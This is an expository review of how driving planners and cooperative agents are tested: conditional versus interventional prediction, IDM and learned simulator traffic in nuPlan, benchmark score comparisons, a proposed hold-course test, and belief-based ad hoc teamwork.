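A model learns the first prediction by conditioning on the path, as if the planner had merely observed someone drive it. The second describes what happens when the planner drives the path regardless. The $do$ is standard notation in causal theory for an action that someone imposes. The two predictions differ by the factor $\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)$, the chance that the recorded human would have made the planner's move after what the other driver had done so far. Humans rarely pull out in front of someone who isn't slowing down, so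 this factor is close to zero for the futures that end in a crash, and the first prediction almost rules them out.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. Both normally follow a version of the IDM in which the car due to arrive later gives way, with some random variation in speed. The robot car instead accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the manoeuvre itself, the human sometimes kept going, and when the human did yield, they began braking much later than predicted.

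They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a prediction model that can take the ego vehicle's next six seconds as an input. They split the six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the predictions for the first two seconds. The car's later movements can't influence what other people do in those first two seconds, so the second and third parts should have contributed nothing, but each contributed roughly a third as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the channel through which the later movements leaked in, that contribution fell to almost zero.

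Tests on recordings don't expose this fault, and may even give better scores to models that have it. The recorded drivers did go when others yielded, so a model that exploits this will predict the recordings better. On a standard measure of how well the model predicts the recorded paths, the leaky version did 13.4% better than a model with no knowledge of the ego vehicle's plans, while the corrected version did only 4.8% better. The two versions scored about the same on two other measures. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how dangerous the fault would be on the road without online testing.

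*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a planner that builds in a simpler form of the mistake. The planner predicts what a driver would do if the ego vehicle weren't there, then attributes any change in behaviour to the ego vehicle. The paper acknowledges that the driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but assumes a single cause as a useful approximation. The approximation fails if the queue ahead clears and the driver, who never meant to let anyone in, speeds up again.

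An agent can also acquire the assumption without explicitly predicting anything, through trial and error among counterparts that never refuse. This can happen, for example, in reinforcement learning among rule-based cars that always brake. Checking takes time, so if every driver in training yields, the agent gets more reward by not checking. Adding some drivers who refuse would preserve the check, but only if they are common enough. With the rewards in the merge example, going without checking remains the best policy as long as fewer than about one driver in 200 refuses.

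### Assuming that nobody will respond

An obvious precaution is to plan as if nobody will ever give way, but a robot moving through a crowd will then stop once its surroundings are complicated enough, because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of each person's path. Poor prediction also seems a likely cause, because a simple model that extends each person's current motion becomes less certain with every step, until the places where people might be cover the whole room. But even with perfect forecasts, the robot has no gap to pass through if people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. A human would keep walking and the group would part, whereas a robot that treats their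 paths as fixed has to go all the way round. During one run in a dining hall at Caltech, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman completed 488 runs in that dining hall at its busiest times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people and robot as making room for each other did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the first. Not counting on cooperation is therefore not always safer, because a robot that finds no way through may swerve instead of stopping.

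The freezing robot makes the same assumption as log replay, so a test with a replayed crowd would seem to justify its caution.

### Planning to influence other people

A planner can avoid both errors only if it has some idea of how its own actions affect other people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made that influence part of the plan. They first estimated a reward function for human drivers from examples of driving, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns values to outcomes such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars. The planner then solves two problems, one inside the other:

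$$\mathbf u_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf u_R}\,R_R\big(x_0,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H^*(x_0,\mathbf u_R)\big)$$

$$\mathbf u_H^*(x_0,\mathbf u_R)\approx\arg\max_{\mathbf u_H}\,R_H(x_0,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current situation, $\mathbf u_R$ and $\mathbf u_H$ are the action sequences of the robot car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards. For each plan it considers, the robot car computes the human's best reply, and it chooses the plan with the highest $R_R$ under that reply.

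On a poster about their work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast two lane changes. A planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that models its influence on the driver merges ahead, predicting that the driver will brake. The second planner also produced tactics that nobody had programmed. It backed up slightly at an intersection to get the human to go first, and it blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

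The second formula is dangerous because it gives the modelled human the robot car's whole sequence of actions, $\mathbf u_R$, including those it hasn't taken yet. Tang and colleagues warned about this advance knowledge. The modelled human also never looks away or insists on going first out of irritation. If $R_H$ puts too much weight on avoiding collisions, the best reply to almost any push is to brake, and the planner will predict that it can push in anywhere. Sadigh describes the arrangement in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* as a leader-follower game with the robot car as leader, but some drivers won't follow.

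In a later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car can inch forward at an intersection and use the other driver's reaction to estimate how attentive or aggressive that driver is. This is the "edge out" policy from the merge example, which the planner finds through optimization.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to handle influence by running five planners in nuPlan's simulator against rule-based cars whose willingness to cooperate varies from run to run. All five planners use the same prediction model, SMART, and the same path-search method. Each figure below comes from 20 runs.

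| Planner | Collisions, on-ramp merge | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts first, then plans | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Predicts reactions to its previous plan only | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Considers only the likeliest reaction | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Keeps the odds of each reaction fixed | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Full method, with probing | 0% | 0% | 5% |

On the on-ramp, the three simpler planners that took their own influence into account crashed more often than the one that ignored it. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to overestimating how cooperative the other drivers were. The planner that considers only the most likely reaction overestimates cooperation because it treats a driver with a 60% chance of yielding as certain to yield. A planner can make both errors. In the left turn, the one that kept the odds fixed had one of the two highest collision rates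 and was also the most likely to get stuck.

The samples are small. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and the 25% rate reflects only five crashes. In a third scenario, a lane change, the full method completed 75% of merges and the predict-first planner completed 37.5%. The second figure can't come from 20 runs, because 37.5% of 20 is 7.5.

Still, the comparison adds to Tang and colleagues' diagnosis. SMART predicts each step using only the earlier steps of the ego vehicle's plan, so later actions can't leak into the prediction, but the simpler planners overestimated cooperation anyway. Preventing this leak doesn't help a planner that discards the less likely reactions, and it doesn't add the examples of refusals that the training data lacked.

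In principle, even the full method could have this problem. It favours assertive moves partly because the model predicts that they will produce a clear reaction, which lowers the estimated risk before the real driver has done anything. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, propose a controller that keeps wide safety margins while another driver's intentions are unclear and relaxes them as its confidence grows. This works well if the confidence comes from watching the driver. If it comes from an overconfident model, the controller reduces the margins when the car still needs them. *INTERACT* (2026) points out that most prediction models still ignore the ego vehicle's intentions. Designers are therefore likely to build the car's influence on other drivers into many more planners.

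### The hold-course test

An evaluator can look for assumed deference by running one scene three times. In the first run the counterpart yields early, in the second it yields late, and in the third it holds its course and speed. Everything else is identical, and the counterpart behaves the same way in all three runs until the moment it starts to brake in the first, so the agent can't distinguish the runs at the start.

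A test is easier to interpret when it changes only one thing. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) includes a driver who runs a stop sign, which gives a planner good reason to revise its expectations. But the same scene also includes simultaneous arrivals, a sudden pedestrian and bad road conditions. If a planner crashes there, it is hard to tell whether the planner had assumed the driver would stop.

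The gap in a hold-course test must be too short for the agent to clear unless the counterpart slows down, because otherwise going first is simply correct. The conflict must also remain avoidable. A crash with a counterpart that holds course counts against the agent only if the agent had time to prevent it; otherwise it may be a false failure. Suppose the agent is travelling at speed $v$ and is a distance $d$ from the point of conflict when an early yielder would begin to brake. If it needs a time $\tau$ to notice that the other car isn't slowing and to react, and can brake at a rate $b$, it can stop in time when

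$$d\;\ge\;v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

After one second of gentle braking at 2 m/s², a driver is 2 m/s slower and one metre further back than a driver who holds course. If the agent needs that second to see the difference and another half second to react, then at 5 m/s it travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 3.1 metres, so it needs 10.6 metres in total. If the evaluator starts the conflict when the agent is six metres away, even a careful planner will fail.

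The evaluator should record whether the agent relied on the other driver to give way, as well as whether the cars touched. The last term of the formula, $v^2/2b$, is the agent's stopping distance, here about three metres. If the agent gets closer than that without braking while the other car still shows no sign of slowing, it is relying on the other driver to prevent a crash. This can also happen in the late-yielding run, where the other driver then brakes and there is no crash to record.

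| Yields early | Yields late | Holds course | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes without slowing | Crashes, or brakes too late | Assumes deference |
| Waits | Waits | Waits | Assumes nobody will respond |
| Goes | Slows, then goes | Stops short | Notices in time |

Human drivers are a reasonable but imperfect standard for "in time". *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a model of human drivers with 26 human demonstrations in each of two versions of an intersection scene, where another car turns right on red instead of yielding to the participant. The model starts with a bias towards expecting others to follow the rules, and the bias weakens once the other car breaks them. An evaluator could use such human responses to choose a realistic $\tau$ and to avoid failing an agent for a crash that an attentive person couldn't have prevented.

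Google changed its software to lower the expected chance that a bus will yield. Rerunning the El Camino scene with a bus that holds its speed would test that change, but only for large vehicles. A car whose driver is looking at a phone may be just as unlikely to stop, and the planner would have to infer that from the car's failure to slow down. The evaluator should repeat the three runs with a small car in place of the bus.

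## Rule-based traffic that always yields

Simulators with "reactive traffic" usually supply cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and brake for whatever is in front of them. This is close to the opposite of a car that holds its course, even though such a car is simple to program. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published IDM in 2000 in a paper about congested traffic, where the main thing to get right is how each driver follows the next. Testers of driving planners need more from the model, because they also want to know what happens when the ego vehicle pushes into a lane or turns across one.

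### How hard an IDM car brakes

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the car's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed on an empty road, and $a$ its maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, sets how late the car eases off as it nears $v_0$. The gap to the vehicle ahead is $s$, and $s^*$ is the gap the formula aims for. In the standard version of the model,

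$$s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $s_0$ is the gap in a standing queue, $T$ the number of seconds the car tries to stay behind the vehicle ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which it is closing on that vehicle, and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking.

As an example, let $a=1$ m/s², $b=2$ m/s², $v_0=15$ m/s, $\delta=4$, $s_0=2$ m and $T=1.5$ s. On an empty road, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) accelerates at about 0.8 m/s². Behind a vehicle at the same speed, it settles about 19 metres back. A five-metre car fits into that gap with seven metres to spare at each end, and every IDM car with these settings leaves a similar gap.

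Now suppose the ego vehicle pulls in 10 metres ahead at 8 m/s. The closing speed is 2 m/s, so

$$s^*=2+15+\frac{10\times 2}{2\sqrt{2}}\approx 24.1\text{ m},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}\approx 1-0.2-\left(\frac{24.1}{10}\right)^2\approx -5.0\text{ m/s}^2$$

That is hard braking, and almost none of it is necessary. The car can avoid hitting the ego vehicle by losing 2 m/s before the 10-metre gap closes, which takes a deceleration of only 0.2 m/s². A human driver would probably lift off the accelerator and let the gap reopen over several seconds. If the ego vehicle pulls in only five metres ahead, the formula gives 22 m/s², more than twice what is possible with tyres on a dry road. Unless the programmer adds a limit, an IDM car can avoid crashes that no real driver could.

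### A car in the next lane doesn't count

The formula needs a vehicle ahead from which to measure $s$. Karnchanachari and colleagues found it hard to choose one because the nearest vehicle was often in the next lane. nuPlan therefore draws a strip along the IDM car's path, as wide as the car, and considers only the nearest object that overlaps it.

An IDM car yields only to a vehicle that is already in its way. In the example, the car keeps accelerating at 0.8 m/s² until a corner of the ego vehicle enters the strip, then brakes at 5 m/s².

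In the merge example, this helps the "always go" policy, which gets its gap by pulling out regardless. For the careful policy, edging out reveals nothing about the other driver, who doesn't respond as long as the vehicle stays outside the strip.

Karnchanachari and colleagues describe a partial remedy for merges, which is to lengthen the footprints of all other objects in proportion to their speed. A vehicle about to cross the strip then overlaps it earlier, so the IDM car slows sooner and less abruptly. However, this may also reward aggressive driving. If the simulator lengthens the ego vehicle's footprint too, a planner that approaches faster will make other cars brake earlier.

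The narrow strip can also make a planner look worse than it is. *nuPlan-R* illustrates a junction where an IDM car keeps to its centre line and takes the right of way as if the ego vehicle weren't there. In eight-second simulations with the same planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 2.33% among IDM cars and 1.45% among the benchmark's learned cars. IDM traffic can therefore overrate a planner that barges in and produce false failures for one that reasonably expects a driver to notice it.

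### Agents trained among cars that stop

Fu and colleagues used Waymax to test what agents learn among IDM cars. They trained the agents with deep Q-learning (DQN), a reinforcement learning method in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action. They trained one set of agents among IDM cars and another among replayed traffic, then tested both sets in both kinds of traffic. The figures are averages over three training runs.

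| Trained among | Collisions when tested among IDM cars | Collisions when tested among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Replayed cars | 4.9% | 8.7% |

The collision rate of the IDM-trained agents nearly quadrupled when the other cars no longer braked for them. Fu and colleagues believe that the agents overfitted to the "easier" IDM cars or exploited them, since agents have little incentive to learn to avoid collisions when the other cars stop by themselves.

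What the IDM-trained agents failed to learn can't explain all of the 25%, because replay produces false failures and Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever caused it. Comparing them with the replay-trained agents gives a rough correction. Switching from IDM cars to replayed cars raised the collision rate by 3.8 percentage points for the replay-trained agents and 18.7 points for the IDM-trained agents. If replay's false failures raised both groups' collision rates equally, about 15 of the 18.7 points reflect what the IDM-trained agents had failed to learn.

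False failures probably didn't affect both groups equally. The replay-trained agents had practised among cars that never brake for them, and may have learned to keep out of the way of a car coming up behind, a skill that is useful mainly in a replay. So 3.8 points probably underestimates the false failures among the IDM-trained agents. On the other hand, those agents covered 163% of the distance that the recorded human had driven. An agent that outruns the human is more likely to hit the car in front than to be hit from behind, which suggests that many of the collisions were the agents' own fault. But 163% is an average, and the agents may still have driven slowly in many episodes.

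The left-hand column of the table shows results in IDM traffic, where there are no replayed vehicles to drive into the ego vehicle. The IDM-trained agents had the advantage of being tested in the kind of traffic they trained in, but they still crashed more often than the replay-trained agents (6.5% against 4.9%). With three runs in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it supports the view that agents learn poorly from training among cars that always stop.

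These agents seem to have learned to drive without watching for others, as if others would always yield. "Exploit" may be the wrong word for this. The agents were penalized for each collision and for leaving the road but not rewarded for progress, so they had little to gain by forcing others to brake.

nuPlan's scoring does give a planner something to gain. Each 15-second scene gets a score from 0 to 100, a weighted average of four parts: time to collision and progress (5 each), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). An at-fault collision with a vehicle reduces the whole score to zero. A planner that waits for a gap and covers 60% of the human's distance loses $0.4\times\tfrac{5}{16}$, or 12.5 points. One that pushes in and covers the full distance loses none of these points, and no part of the score measures how hard the car behind had to brake. If that car does hit it from behind,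 the rules excuse the planner.

### A learned model in place of the rule

If planners score well because IDM cars always give way, their scores should fall in more lifelike traffic. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tests this by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART, the learned model that also supplied the predictions in Mustafa and colleagues' comparison. SMART divides movement into short standard pieces and predicts each vehicle's next piece from the recent movement of everything nearby, much as a language model predicts the next word. A SMART car can therefore respond to a vehicle in the next lane. It can also change lanes, make a U-turn or pull over.

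The researchers tested 13 planners and a replay of the original human driver on Val14, a set of more than 1,000 nuPlan scenes of 14 types. The table shows some of the results.

| Planner | Method | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human driving | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Imitation of human driving | 77 | 72 |
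| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 |
| Replayed human | Recording | 80 | 76 |

Twelve of the 13 planners scored two to eight points lower among SMART cars than among IDM cars. The IDM planner, which drives the ego vehicle by the same formula as the IDM traffic, stayed at 77. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing in IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance because IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early.

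In their breakdown by type of scene, the steepest and most consistent losses came where the ego vehicle was following another vehicle. All 13 planners scored lower when it was stopping behind another vehicle, and 12 scored lower when it was behind a long vehicle, where none scored higher. CaRL lost 8 to 11 points in each of the four types of scene where the ego vehicle follows another or stands in traffic. Nobody has to yield to the ego vehicle in most of these scenes, so a loss of yielding can't explain much of the drop.

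A more likely explanation is that an IDM car is easy to follow, since it keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed smoothly by a formula, whereas a SMART car may turn off or stop at the roadside. Results from Karnchanachari and colleagues fit this. They tested a planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed without reacting to other vehicles. Behind a long vehicle, it scored 0.17 out of 1 in replayed traffic and 0.44 among IDM cars. The vehicle ahead can't have yielded to the planner, so it presumably drove on and got out of the way.

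Scores often rose with SMART cars in scenes where yielding does matter. Ten of the 13 planners did better in lane changes, and eight did better when starting a right turn, where PlanTF gained almost 12 points. Only four did better when starting a left turn. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the gains to SMART cars' attention to neighbouring lanes, which lets them make room before the ego vehicle is fully in front of them. This suggests that, in ordinary lane changes, the IDM cars' failure to react to the next lane lowered planners' scores more than their yielding afterwards raised them.

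Simulating traffic with SMART may also make planners look better than they are. To keep the simulation repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always chose the movement to which the model gave the highest probability. As with Mustafa and colleagues' planner that considered only the most likely reaction, this can leave out drivers who refuse to yield, who are needed to test whether a planner assumes others will yield.

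### CaRL and the dense lane change

Of the planners compared, CaRL is the most likely to exploit traffic that yields, because it learned by trial and error in nuPlan's own traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rewarded the planner for completing its route and ended the episode when it crashed, so it could easily learn that forcing its way into traffic increases its reward.

On Val14, CaRL shows little sign of having done so. It lost three points when the traffic switched to SMART cars, fewer than most of the imitation planners, which had never driven among IDM cars in training. CaRL's training may explain this. Hagedorn and colleagues describe it as trained with IDM cars, but Jaeger and colleagues randomly chose IDM or replayed traffic, with equal probability, at the start of each training episode. In about half the episodes, the other cars would not brake for CaRL. The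 Waymax results suggest that training with replayed traffic is useful, even if some of the crashes it teaches an agent to avoid would never happen on a real road.

A harder test produced a much larger fall. Hagedorn and colleagues took lane-change scenes at three traffic densities from interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes with added vehicles.

| Planner | Low density, IDM → SMART | Medium density | High density |
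|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

In dense traffic, CaRL fell from 66 to 29. The researchers take this as a sign that the planner is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. In one of their examples, which fits this reading well, CaRL makes a sudden, unexpected lane change inside an intersection and collides with a SMART car.

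But PlanCNN, which imitates recorded human driving and never trained among IDM cars, fell from 61 to 0. So did GC-PGP, another imitation planner. Both fell further than CaRL, so training among IDM cars can't be the obvious cause of CaRL's fall. Each density also has only ten scenes, and an at-fault collision sets a scene's score to zero, so four extra crashes would be enough to explain CaRL's 37-point drop. The scores also suggest that chance plays a large part. Among IDM cars, CaRL did much better at high density than at medium density, although there is no good reason to expect that.

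The IDM planner can do little except follow the car ahead and has no rule for choosing a gap and moving over, yet it scored 53 in the densest SMART traffic, compared with CaRL's 29. Hagedorn and colleagues note that a lane change was often impossible at that density and that the rule-based planners coped by, for example, not attempting one. It is unclear from these ten scenes whether CaRL had learned to count on others to brake or could not handle traffic denser than any it had seen.

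### A second learned model disagrees

*nuPlan-R* appeared a month after the SMART study and made the same substitution with a different learned model. Rule-based planners again lost points, but imitation planners mostly gained. On a random selection of scenes, PlanTF's score rose from 78.86 to 84.98. The replayed human's score rose from 75.86 to 94.25, whereas in the SMART study it had fallen from 80 to 76.

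The headline figures come from different sets of scenes, but both groups also tested on Test14-hard, a set of scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly. Both used the same metric for it, nuPlan's closed-loop score. *nuPlan-R* also reports a success rate and a measure of balanced performance, which the figures below leave out.

| Planner on Test14-hard | IDM cars, SMART study | IDM cars, *nuPlan-R* | SMART cars | Learned cars of *nuPlan-R* |
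|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 75.2 | 74 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 76.1 | 72 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 68.8 | 63 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 60.3 | 58 | 73.4 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 42.8 | 41 | 46.1 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 62.3 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Replayed human | 69 | 68.8 | 64 | 85.9 |

Among IDM cars, the two groups' scores agree to within about a point and a half for everything in the table. That rules out the choice of scenes and the scoring as explanations, leaving the learned traffic. The effect is large enough to change which planner wins, since PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points among SMART cars but loses to it by six among *nuPlan-R* cars.

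The replayed human's results may help explain the difference. Replaying the human in reactive traffic reverses the usual roles, because the ego vehicle repeats a recording while the other cars can do something new. Jaeger and colleagues ran the replayed human on Val14 in both of nuPlan's original modes. Its collision score was 98.8 out of 100 among replayed cars and 85.6 among IDM cars. Its scores for progress, comfort and staying on the road were identical in both modes because it drove exactly the same path. The collision score was lower in reactive traffic because an IDM car might be waiting in a place that was empty in the recording, and the replayed human drove into it.

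A replayed human's score in reactive traffic mainly measures the traffic. The score will be high if the other cars are good at avoiding a driver who can't respond to them, or if they hardly depart from the recording. Full replay scores 94 on Val14, so either could explain the 94.25 in *nuPlan-R*.

The benchmark's design makes the second explanation plausible, at least in part. At each step, a formula based on distance, relative speed and direction selects the cars most involved with the ego vehicle. Only these react, and the rest replay the recording. The model that moves the reactive cars also receives a goal for each one, presumably taken from where the car ended up in the recording. SMART receives no goals, so its cars are freer to end up elsewhere. SMART's cars also take account of the ego vehicle's movements only every half second, compared with every tenth of a second in *nuPlan-R*.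 At 15 m/s, a car covers 7.5 metres in half a second.

Traffic that stays close to the recording should suit planners that drive like the recorded human, and PlanTF and Diffusion Planner both learned by imitation. PDM-Closed instead generates 15 paths at each moment, from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the best by a formula much like nuPlan's own score. The path it picks may differ from the human's and so bring it into conflict with cars heading for their recorded destinations. This would explain the pattern in the table, but nobody has tested it. Removing those destinations from the traffic model and rerunning the planners would test it directly.

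The imitation planners do badly among IDM cars partly because those cars get in their way, so some of their gain may also be legitimate. Jaeger and colleagues report that IDM cars regularly block the road, and that PlanTF's progress score on Val14 was 90.7 among replayed cars but 77.2 among IDM cars, while its collision score rose slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2. If learned cars keep moving as people do, some of PlanTF's gain in *nuPlan-R* comes from removing an unfair handicap. Some could equally come from cars that give way more readily at junctions than real drivers do, and the score alone does not distinguish the two causes.

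Realism measures don't settle which traffic to choose, because they compare cars with a recording and reveal little about how a car responds when the ego vehicle does something the human didn't. Each learned model beats IDM on its developers' own measures. Over eight seconds, SMART cars stayed within 0.75 metres of the recorded positions on average, against 9.6 metres for IDM cars. The cars in *nuPlan-R* match the recorded mix of movements and distribution of times to collision more closely than IDM cars do. Yet the replayed human scored lower among SMART cars than among IDM cars.

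Every score in these tables is an estimate of $J(\pi,\sigma)$ for one particular $\sigma$, and changing $\sigma$ can move the score by more than the difference between two good planners. *AETHER* found that even switching between two kinds of IDM traffic can do this. A developer who tests in only one kind of traffic therefore can't tell a better planner from one that suits that traffic. It is fairly safe to say that PDM-Closed scores a few points higher because of the IDM cars, since it lost points among both of the learned models. Whether PlanTF is the better planner in difficult scenes remains open, and a fourth simulator wouldn't help settle the question unless someone had first checked how its cars respond.

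## Ad hoc teamwork: fixed teammates in cooperative tests

A driving planner can do well if other drivers keep out of its way. Two robots carrying a table, or two players cooking soup in a video game, have to help each other because neither can do the job alone. A test of a cooperative agent measures how well the pair works, so the result depends heavily on which partner the evaluator supplies.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of cooperating with teammates one has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set it as a challenge for AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Their example is a group of strangers who run to help an injured cyclist in a park. Somebody has to call an ambulance and somebody has to check the cyclist's breathing, but the strangers don't all speak the same language or know who has a phone or first-aid training.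 Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that the agent can't reprogram its teammates, although its actions may influence them, and that everyone shares a goal.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The evaluator collects a pool of programs, each of which belongs to at least one team that meets a set standard. The evaluator then draws a team from the pool, removes one member at random and has each candidate fill the place in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate.

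Most tests since then have used *fixed teammates*, which usually react to the agent but don't adapt to it. Such a teammate may fetch a plate once the agent has filled the pot, but unlike a human partner, it never changes its habits to suit the agent.

### Scoring an agent with many teammates

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, follows what is now the standard protocol. A developer trains the agent with one set of teammates, and the evaluator tests it with a held-out set that it has never met. The simplest score is the average return over the held-out teammates. However, a low return may mean that the agent cooperated badly or that the teammate was hopeless. *JaxAHT* therefore divides each return by what the teammate's *best response* achieves, which is the policy that does as well as possible with that one teammate:

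$$\text{score}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(\pi,\sigma_i)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma_i),\sigma_i)}$$

Here $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ are the held-out teammates, and $J$ is the expected return, as before.

Pairing agents that trained separately is called *cross-play*. For example, suppose a kitchen has a counter in the middle, and each delivered dish earns 20 points. Agent A and its training partner both learned to walk round the counter clockwise, while agent B and its partner learned to walk anticlockwise. Agent C watches which way its partner sets off and follows. A and B are each the best response to their own partner.

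| Agent | With A's partner | With B's partner | Average return | Score relative to best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 110 | 0.56 |
| B | 40 | 180 | 110 | 0.60 |
| C | 160 | 160 | 160 | 0.84 |

If the evaluator tests A and B only with their own partners, both look better than C. With the other's partner, each spends most of the game blocking the way. A and B have the same average return, but B has a higher relative score because its 40 out of a possible 200 is a larger share than A's 20 out of 180.

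The average can still hide a complete failure. An agent that works perfectly with five teammates and not at all with a sixth averages 0.83, almost the same as C. An evaluator should therefore also report the agent's lowest score with any teammate.

Neither direction round the counter is better, so an agent cannot work out from the task alone which one a stranger will choose. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare the problem to learning to drive among people who all keep to one side of the road. They relabel parts of the game during training so that the agent also meets mirror images of its partners' habits. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints, this raised scores with unfamiliar teammates by up to 17%.

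The best response to a teammate is hard to find in a complicated game. *JaxAHT* estimated it by training one agent for each teammate, testing every agent with every teammate, and keeping the highest return for each teammate. Some agents trained with a varied population then beat these estimates, perhaps because skills learned with easy partners helped them with difficult ones, so *JaxAHT* raised the estimates accordingly. A relative score of 1 therefore means that an agent did as well as any found so far, and its score may fall if someone finds a better partner for one of the teammates.

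### Working out who the teammate is

Agent C needed only a glance to identify its partner's habit. In harder games, many agents keep a list of possible teammate *types*, each a complete policy, and update their beliefs about which type they are playing with. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse the general form of this method, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The belief in a type $\theta$ comes from Bayes' rule:

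$$\Pr(\theta\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\sigma_\theta(b_k\mid h_k)$$

$P(\theta)$ is the belief before the game starts, and $\sigma_\theta(b_k\mid h_k)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ would have taken the action the teammate took at step $k$. The agent then weights each possible future by these beliefs and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a cook is either an onion-carrier, who fetches onions on 90% of trips and plates on the rest, or a plate-carrier, who fetches onions on 20% of trips. The agent initially considers the two equally likely. After three onion trips, the odds that the cook is an onion-carrier are $(0.9/0.2)^3$, or about 91 to 1.

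PLASTIC-Policy, another well-known method, doesn't use explicit models of the types. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps records of play with past teams. For each team, it finds the recorded situation closest to the current one and compares what happened next in the record with what happened next in the current game. A close match is evidence that the current teammates resemble that team.

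Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the teammate's true type is on the list, the agent gives it a nonzero probability at the start, and the type never changes. If the type does change, the agent can end up ruling out every type on the list. In one of their examples, a teammate has two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, and its type is chosen at random each round. Once the teammate has played both actions, the agent gives both types zero probability, because each type would have played only one of them. The agent can then no longer predict what the teammate will do.

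Usually the agent's beliefs become slow to change rather than collapsing. In the kitchen, each plate trip divides the odds favoring onions by 8. If the cook switches to plates after three onion trips, the agent needs three plate trips to revise its belief, compared with 22 if the cook switches after 30 onion trips.

One remedy is to limit how sure the agent can become. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes TALENTS, an agent that sorts recorded play into clusters of similar strategies and estimates during a game which cluster its partner belongs to. After each update, it shares a little weight among all the clusters. If the agent in the kitchen shared 1% of its belief equally between the two types after every trip, the odds could never exceed about 199 to 1, and three plate trips would always be enough. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for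 Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier paper on TALENTS, tested a version without this step. When the partner changed during an episode, that version kept playing to the original partner's strategy and its reward fell.

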